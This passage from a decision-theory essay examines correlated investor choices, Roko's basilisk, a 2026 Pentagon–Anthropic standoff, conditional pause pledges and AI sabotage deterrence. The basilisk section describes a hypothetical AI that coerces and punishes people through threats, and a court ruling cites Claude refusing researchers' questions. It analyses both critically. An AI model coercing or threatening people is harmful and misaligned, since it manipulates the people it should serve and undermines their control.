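How much this disagreement matters depends on how many people have to decline before anything changes. Suppose a start-up invites ten people to invest 10 million dollars each, and it can't open with less than 60 million. All ten are inclined to invest. One of them considers declining. For each of the other nine separately, let *c* be the chance that his reasoning is so closely linked to hers that he declines if she does. The start-up fails to open if five or more decline, so at least four of the nine must go the same way as she does:

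$$P(\text{fails} \mid \text{she declines}) = \sum_{k=4}^{9} \binom{9}{k} c^{k} (1-c)^{9-k}.$$

| Correlation *c* | Average amount withdrawn | Chance that the start-up fails to open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | 0% |
| 10% | $19 million | 0.8% |
| 25% | $32.5 million | 17% |
| 50% | $55 million | 75% |
| 75% | $77.5 million | 99% |
| 100% | $100 million | 100% |

With no correlation, the start-up loses 10 million dollars and opens anyway. She has an even chance of stopping it only when *c* is about 39 per cent. (If exactly five of the others were going to invest, her choice would settle the matter by itself, but a CDT agent would count that too.)

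Now suppose that venture capitalists would make up any shortfall nine times in ten. Even if all ten investors reason identically, declining lowers the chance that the start-up opens by only 10 percentage points. At a correlation of 25 per cent, it lowers the chance by less than 2 points. If Tallinn is right about venture capital, the size of his class hardly matters unless it includes venture capitalists, few of whom are likely to share his worries about AI.

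The post's author suggested that Anthropic would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. Tallinn was fairly confident that it would have raised an equivalent amount anyway, perhaps at a better valuation. He acknowledged that investors known for caring about safety may have helped the company recruit its first staff. In a separate discussion, someone told Dai that he could have invested while publicly denying that this was an endorsement, since his money was too small a part of the total to matter. A critic replied that early investors matter much more than later ones, and that much of the early staff joined because safety people seemed to approve. The critic also thought that investors who speak out risk exclusion from later funding rounds. If these claims are right, one person's investment has a larger effect than the table suggests, but the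 extra effect is causal.

A correlated group also has to count what it would lose by declining to invest. If all ten investors would have given their profits to safety work, and venture capitalists replace them, the start-up still opens but safety work loses the donations. So even full correlation doesn't show that declining is the better policy. The value of the donations is uncertain. Tallinn acknowledged that he can't easily sell shares in private companies, so his policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Dai said he didn't regret missing a return that a questioner put at 350 times the investment, partly because he finds it hard to identify projects he is confident won't do more harm than good.

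### How large is the class?

Dai thinks the class is tiny because people don't run clean decision procedures. Two people who both worry about AI may still differ in their tolerance for risk, ethical views, giving habits and impressions of a company's founders. Any of these differences can lead one to invest and the other to decline. Tallinn and Dai made opposite choices about the same company, which suggests that any correlation between them was weak.

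One reader objected that correlation can be partial, and thought that a version of FDT that allowed for degrees of similarity should do roughly what people intuitively expect of the theory. In the investment example, a correlation of 10 per cent nearly doubles the money that one investor's decision withdraws, from 10 to 19 million dollars, but almost never stops the start-up. Weak correlation therefore matters most when every contribution makes a small difference or when a great many people are deciding. If an investor's reasoning had a 1 per cent chance of settling the choice of each of 1,000 others, it would change the decisions of ten of them on average. Nobody in the exchange could measure whether the true figure was 1 per cent or zero. Tallinn noted that his policy matched those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, but shared information or advice could produce that match without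 any logical connection.

Another reply narrowed the class further. Suppose an investor would ordinarily invest but declines only because she believes in FDT. People who have never accepted FDT don't take the step in reasoning that changed her mind, so they still invest. On this view, following FDT lets someone influence only others who follow it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the same problem for an agent that reasons about its similarity to others. Two agents may have been alike until one started to take the likeness into account. That agent needs a reason to think the correlation survives this extra step.

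The reply is a strong objection to the claim that investors' choices correlate simply because they think alike, but it doesn't address prediction. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't need to believe in FDT, only to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay. Similarly, a founder who starts a company only if she expects certain people to invest could respond to their policies before any of them chooses. But a policy of not investing won't stop her if she expects venture capitalists to fund the company instead.

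DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also doubts that people or early AIs should base decisions on such correlations. He discusses cooperation in which agents compromise with the values of distant agents who decide in similar ways. In the model of decision-making he sketches, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, cautious AI developers shouldn't assume that their restraint is linked to that of less cautious rivals, though what a developer visibly does may still causally influence rivals.

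Dai thinks the situation could change for much more capable agents. They might adopt decision procedures that are easy to reason about, and simulate one another well enough to see what one agent's choice implies about another's. He adds that these simulations could set off commitment races.

### Roko's basilisk

Developers influence a future AI causally, by deciding how to build it. In the thought experiment Roko's basilisk, the AI seems to influence people who lived before it existed. Roko, a LessWrong user, proposed it in July 2010. As LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* recounts, he suggested that an otherwise benevolent AI might punish people who had known about existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or future) but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. The thought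 experiment is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly expose someone to the threat.

The argument needs four premises:

1. A powerful AI will exist and will want people to have helped bring it about.
2. Some people today can work out whether it will punish those who didn't help.
3. It will carry out the punishment even though their help can no longer make a difference.
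4. People who foresee the punishment will help.

Roko had in mind two agents that know each other's source code. Alice lives first and can leave money to Bob, who doesn't exist yet. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him the money and things she dislikes if she didn't. She can read this in his code, so the threat works on her before he exists. The threat works only if Bob is updateless, since a CDT agent wouldn't punish her afterwards and she could see that in his code.

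Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, later accounts often got this backwards and presented the argument as an appeal for donations. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. Many outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument, though the users had generally rejected it.

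The simplest objection is that punishing people later gains the AI nothing causally and uses up resources. This defeats the third premise for a CDT agent, but Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014 that challenges to CDT also put the objection in doubt. An updateless AI still needs its policy to have affected what people did. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be the share of people who help if the AI's policy is to punish, and *h*<sub>0</sub> the share who help if it isn't. If each helper is worth *B* to the AI and each punishment costs it *K*, punishing is the better policy only when

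$$(h_1 - h_0)\,B > (1 - h_1)\,K.$$

For the threat to work, people would have to be able to tell an AI that will punish them from one that only seems likely to. People today can't read the program of an AI that nobody has built, or predict its behavior in detail. Some may be frightened into helping, but they would be just as frightened if the AI that eventually appeared never punished anyone. The two shares are then equal, the left side is zero, and the AI has no reason to punish. It would do best if people believed in the punishment and it never had to use any resources on punishing them. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

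The resources needed for punishment are a weaker safeguard than this lack of knowledge. If a helper is worth 100 units to the AI, each punishment uses 1 unit, and 1 per cent of people would help anyway, the policy benefits the AI once about 2 per cent of people help. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small random sample of the worlds where it exists. That reduces the resources spent on punishment, the right side of the inequality, but the gain from extra helpers, the left side, stays at zero unless the AI's actual policy affects what people do.

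The same post treats many people's continuing distress about the basilisk as a sign that the threat works. Their distress shows that a story about an AI can affect people, but it doesn't show that the AI's later decision affects them. A commenter suggested a better test, which is to write a simple program whose reasoning leads it to give in to such a threat, and then check each step.

People can also defeat the fourth premise by refusing to give in, because an AI that can predict their refusal has no motive to threaten them. In his first response to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended accepting mutually beneficial trades with such agents, ignoring their blackmail, and not thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can gain by reading each other, a blackmail target has no such reason to study the blackmailer.

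An AI might have committed to punishing people regardless of their policy, as a firm blackmailer does. But someone who wanted to give in would still need to know which AI to obey. Many AIs are possible, and each could threaten people who helped one of the others. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* replies that agents able to compete in this way could also coordinate. Even if they did, people today could not know what the AIs had agreed to demand, and the AIs might equally well agree not to make threats.

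The same lack of knowledge would undermine a friendlier bargain. Suppose a developer offers to release an AI if it will later share half of everything it gains. The developer can't tell from the AI's code whether it would share, but releases it anyway because an even chance of getting half seems better than nothing. Since the AI is released whether or not it would share, sharing only means giving up half its gains. Sharing would benefit the AI only if the developer were more than twice as likely to release an AI that would share as one that wouldn't. A developer who understood AI minds well enough to tell the two apart might not need the bargain, because the same understanding could help the developer build an AI that shared without one.

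## Threats and pledges between AI developers, governments and rivals

Unlike an AI that doesn't exist yet, which nobody can question or sue, governments and AI companies can watch each other, and they make threats and promises in public. They don't need updateless reasoning to do so, because most threats and promises bring ordinary benefits when the parties will deal with each other again, others are watching, or a court may intervene. Evidence of updateless reasoning would have to be an act that left someone worse off and could bring no such benefit later. Nobody in the cases below claimed to be reasoning updatelessly.

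### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Department of Defense. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the contract held the military to the same usage policy as everyone else. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes" instead. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The Pentagon said it had no interest in doing either but refused to give the guarantee.

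On Tuesday, 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company had until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept. According to *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026), officials said that if it refused, they might cancel the contract, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that might let them use Claude without the company's consent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed what each option would involve in *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026).

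| Step | Harm to Anthropic | Cost to the Pentagon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the contract | Loses $200 million, less than 1 per cent of revenue | Has to replace Claude on classified networks | Carried out |
| Declare a supply chain risk | Also loses business with military contractors | Also disrupts its contractors and invites lawsuits | Carried out under two laws |
| Invoke the Defense Production Act | Has to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms | Keeps Claude, but may lose in court | Not used |

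Amodei refused on Thursday, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On Friday President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Duffy recounts in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Hegseth announced the designation shortly after the deadline and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth gave his own department six months to stop using Claude.

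Cancelling the contract would have been no more of a threat than a buyer's refusal to pay the asking price. The designation is different, because if the Pentagon had believed that Anthropic couldn't respond to pressure, it could have just cancelled the contract and bought from a competitor. Going further hurt the Pentagon too. More than a week before the deadline, a senior official told Axios that removing Claude would be very painful, and that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic paid "a price for forcing our hand".

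Supporters of the designation could reply that it was a precaution, since a military that distrusts a supplier has reason to keep the supplier's products out of its contractors' systems as well as its own. If that was the motive, Hegseth was warning of what he would do anyway. But Hegseth also demanded in his announcement that contractors end business with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military, which a precaution of this kind would not require.

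### Two sides that had committed in public

Mowshowitz compared Anthropic to a driver in a game of Chicken who has thrown her steering wheel out of the window. The company had recruited staff and won customers on its reputation for preventing misuse of its AI. He argued that it might lose a large share of its employees if it gave in. Nothing physically stopped Amodei from signing, so this was a commitment only in the sense that other people would have penalized him for breaking it.

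The Pentagon could have seen this before the deadline, when prediction markets gave Anthropic only a 14 per cent chance of complying. But the Pentagon had made backing down harder by setting a public deadline and declaring, through a spokesman, that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. Unlike a driver in Chicken, it could still have avoided the crash without accepting Anthropic's terms, by cancelling the contract, giving up Claude and taking no further action.

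Outsiders found it harder to judge whether the Pentagon would carry out its threat. Mowshowitz thought it had probably given up on the designation, but by the time he wrote his follow-up, *Anthropic and the DoW*, two days later, the Pentagon's spokesman had repeated the threat. One reason for doubt was that the Pentagon was also threatening to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Amodei pointed out that the threat to ban Claude treated it as a security risk, while the threat to compel its supply treated it as essential to national security. The more the Pentagon needed Claude, the more it would lose by banning it, so the second threat made the first harder to believe.

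Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, said afterwards that the two sides had been only a few words from agreement. Anthropic said the offered compromise came with legal language that would let the military ignore the safeguards whenever it wanted. The two sides may have misjudged how close they were to a deal if Michael was right, but Anthropic's account implies that no deal was available.

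### Why refuse, and why carry out the threat?

CDT can explain Anthropic's refusal without updatelessness. The same markets put the chance of a designation at 16 per cent. If a designation would come only after a refusal, and the chance of a refusal was 86 per cent, then refusing carried about a 19 per cent risk of designation. On those odds, and leaving out the other two penalties, a CDT agent refuses if it expects giving in to do more than about a fifth as much harm as the designation would. A company that expected to lose much of its staff by giving in could easily expect that much harm.

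If Anthropic had been certain of the designation, a CDT agent in its position would have refused only if it thought giving in was worse. It could have thought so because of what the military might do with its models. Amodei gave reasons of this kind when he said that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Schwarz's proud Donald likewise refuses to pay because of what he cares about, which requires no special decision theory.

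The Pentagon's decision to carry out its threat is more puzzling, since the threat had already failed by Friday evening. However, the Pentagon also had other suppliers to consider. Mowshowitz cites a report that officials hoped the dispute would push OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to accept "all lawful use" as well. Reputation can make it worthwhile to carry out a failed threat, even for an agent that considers only the future. In the first example of a threat, Ann loses 5 by punishing Ben. If three other people are watching and each will give her 2 more as a result, she gains 6 and comes out 1 ahead.

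This also explains why an opponent may threaten someone she expects to refuse. The argument for refusing blackmail assumes that carrying out the threat leaves her worse off. If she gains from the example it sets, a reputation for refusing doesn't protect the target. She may even prefer a target with that reputation if she wants to make an example of someone well known.

### The other targets

Solidarity among the onlookers could have removed that gain. If one of Ann's three onlookers is certain not to pay, punishing Ben earns her only 4, which is less than the 5 it costs her. Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to build similar solidarity with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It said that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that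 the letter asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing together. It started with a few hundred signatures and reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of the rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

The signatories could not commit their employers, though. They could make giving in more damaging to the companies by leaving, and OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics did resign over its dealings with the Pentagon. But xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use", so the companies could no longer all refuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but still hoped for a deal. OpenAI announced one shortly after Hegseth's declaration.

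OpenAI claimed that its contract contained all the safeguards Anthropic had asked for and more. If so, OpenAI didn't give in on the substance, and the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic can't have been mainly about the terms. But OpenAI's deal still made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, because the Pentagon now had a replacement. By June, Michael said the department had completed about two thirds of the move to other suppliers. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* says he described the disruption as minimal, though he had a strong incentive to play it down.

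The safeguards in OpenAI's contract depend on a government promise that Duffy doubts anyone can enforce. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breached it, though it doesn't expect to need to. Anthropic had also thought it was free to walk away. Astral Codex Ten adds that the uses in question would be classified, so a company might not be able to complain about a breach in public or prove it in court. OpenAI says its deal also includes technical restrictions, which may protect it better than a promise that outsiders can't check.

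### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. Courts can weaken a threat by undoing the harm, and they can also leave the threatener worse off for carrying it out.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes her finding that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three measures were in place. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could still access its models once the military had them, which the government later dropped. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

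On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, doesn't limit supply chain risks to those posed by an "adversary". The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included that Claude had once refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

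The judges applied different laws and also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had used the designation to punish Anthropic for criticism. The majority in Washington concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, which the majority saw as a precaution against an unreliable product. Because the majority asked only whether the precaution was reasonable, its ruling doesn't show that Hegseth would have taken it if he had had nothing to gain by pressuring Anthropic.

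The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic has no force. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that a contractor may still use Claude for unrelated work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

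If the ruling stands, the next threat of this kind will be more credible, because the Pentagon will know that it can lawfully carry out at least part of such a threat. The next target will also know that Anthropic survived, although commentators had feared in February that the designation might destroy it. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that it raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

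### If-then commitments

AI companies have also made promises about their own conduct, often as the kind of if-then commitments that Holden Karnofsky examined in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if its AI gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the AI if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to protect the model against theft and misuse or delay it.

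Karnofsky mainly argued that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects no danger for decades gives up little by making a conditional promise, since he doesn't expect the condition to be met. The promise also gives developers time to prepare the safeguards without slowing anything down before there is a reason to. He hoped regulators would learn from companies' voluntary commitments which rules work.

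The same feature makes these promises hard to rely on. They are easy to make while the condition seems remote but become hard to keep once it is met, and an updateful company that can still change its policy will reconsider at that point.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an if-then commitment. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic won't pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

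Its stated reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would go on and set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Under the new condition, the policy also no longer requires the company to pause when its rivals are close behind, which is when competition is most likely to tempt it to cut corners.

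The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but Anthropic denied that the two were connected. The Pentagon was asking about permitted uses of Claude, which a promise to pause training did not affect. A policy rewrite this large also takes longer than a few days, although the contract dispute had been going on since January.

Incentives alone can explain why Anthropic kept its limits on military use but dropped its promise to pause in the same week. Abandoning the limits would have angered staff and customers at once. Keeping the promise might have lost the company its place among the leading developers, and few customers would leave because it had dropped the promise.

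Suppose two companies can each race or pause. If both race, each gets 0, and if both pause, each gets 5. If only one pauses, it loses 10 and the other gets 8. If a company promises to pause whatever its rival does, the rival gets 8 for racing and 5 for pausing, so it races. If the company promises to pause only if the rival does, the rival gets 0 for racing and 5 for pausing, so it pauses. An updateless company would therefore make the second promise, unless its prior gave it reason to think that pausing alone would influence others. UDT doesn't imply that Anthropic should have kept its original promise. It also doesn't clearly support the new policy, which depends on who is ahead rather than on whether rivals would pause too.

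The pledge also reached people other than rivals. Some may have joined Anthropic, bought from it or argued for lighter regulation because they believed it would pause. To them, the change may look like Parfit's hitchhiker keeping the money once he is home. The comparison is imperfect, because the company had published a policy that it could revise, and because the people who trusted it can still leave or stop trusting it, which an updateful company has to take into account.

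### Letting outsiders watch

A company that promises to pause only if others do needs to know what the others are doing. In the example, a company that secretly keeps racing gets 8 until its rival notices, and 0 if the rival then starts racing again. If the rival will detect the breach with probability *d* before the company gains anything, cheating has an expected payoff of 8(1 − *d*), compared with 5 for pausing. Pausing is better when *d* is above 37.5 per cent, so monitoring can deter cheating without being perfect.

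In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company that lets evaluators in on its own gives up much less than one that pauses, because it loses some secrecy but can keep training models. It may also gain trust by being first. Ordinary reciprocity, or concern about looking less open than a competitor, would explain Altman's pledge.

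The pledges could make stronger promises possible later, but only if evaluators can see enough and are free to report what they find. If an evaluator who finds a breach can tell only the company responsible, that company's rivals learn nothing. Amodei also proposed that companies coordinate the pace of development, which is closer to a promise to pause together, but he did not commit Anthropic to pausing alone.

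### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

States could try to restrain each other with threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state knows that if it tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, so none tries. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them.

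Unlike the nuclear retaliation in Kavka's paradox, sabotage comes before the harm and may prevent it. A state that expects a rival to dominate it may therefore want to sabotage the rival's AI project even if announcing the plan deters nobody. By the cost test, the announcement would then be a warning rather than a threat, and it would be credible even from a state that follows CDT.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival succeeded. Sabotage has an even chance of stopping a real bid for dominance, and it costs the state 20 in exposure and lasting hostility. If *p* is the probability that the project is a real bid that would otherwise succeed, sabotage is worth

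$$0.5 \times 100p - 20 = 50p - 20,$$

which is positive when *p* is above 40 per cent. The state has to estimate *p* from outside, and this is where critics see the first weakness. Companies use large data centres for ordinary products as well, and an improvement in algorithms may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Suppose one large project in ten is a real bid, and the state's spies raise the alarm about 80 per cent of the real ones. Its decision then depends on how often they raise a false alarm about the others:

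| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Value of sabotage after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 12.0 |
| 10% | 47% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 31% | −4.6 |

At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the state does better not to attack, and its rival can work that out, so the threat isn't credible. At 10 per cent the threat is credible, but more than half of the attacks hit projects that weren't bids for dominance. False alarms also weaken deterrence because a state has less to gain by not bidding for dominance if it may suffer sabotage anyway.

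A second objection is that red lines for AI are hard to draw and enforce. States can tie a nuclear threat to an unmistakable event, such as a missile launch, but AI improves in small steps and nobody knows which one would bring dominance. A rival may cross a vague line by accident, and it can go right up to a precise one or reach the same capability by a route the line doesn't cover. At each step, the threatening state may also prefer to wait, since one more month adds only a little danger while an attack would lower its payoff by 20 today.

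Credibility also depends on how the victim would respond. If the response caused the saboteur a further loss of 30, its losses would total 50, and it would gain nothing overall from sabotage even if it was certain about the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making the escalation steps clear in advance, building data centres far from cities, and giving rivals more insight into each other's projects. In the example, these measures would reduce the saboteur's losses and the rate of false alarms, but they would also make it easier to attack a project that threatens nobody.

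Retaliation for sabotage, unlike the sabotage itself, raises Kavka's problem, because hitting back doesn't restore a ruined data centre and may start a war. But even a state that follows CDT would have reason to retaliate if it expected further attacks, and states nearly always have to deal with each other again.
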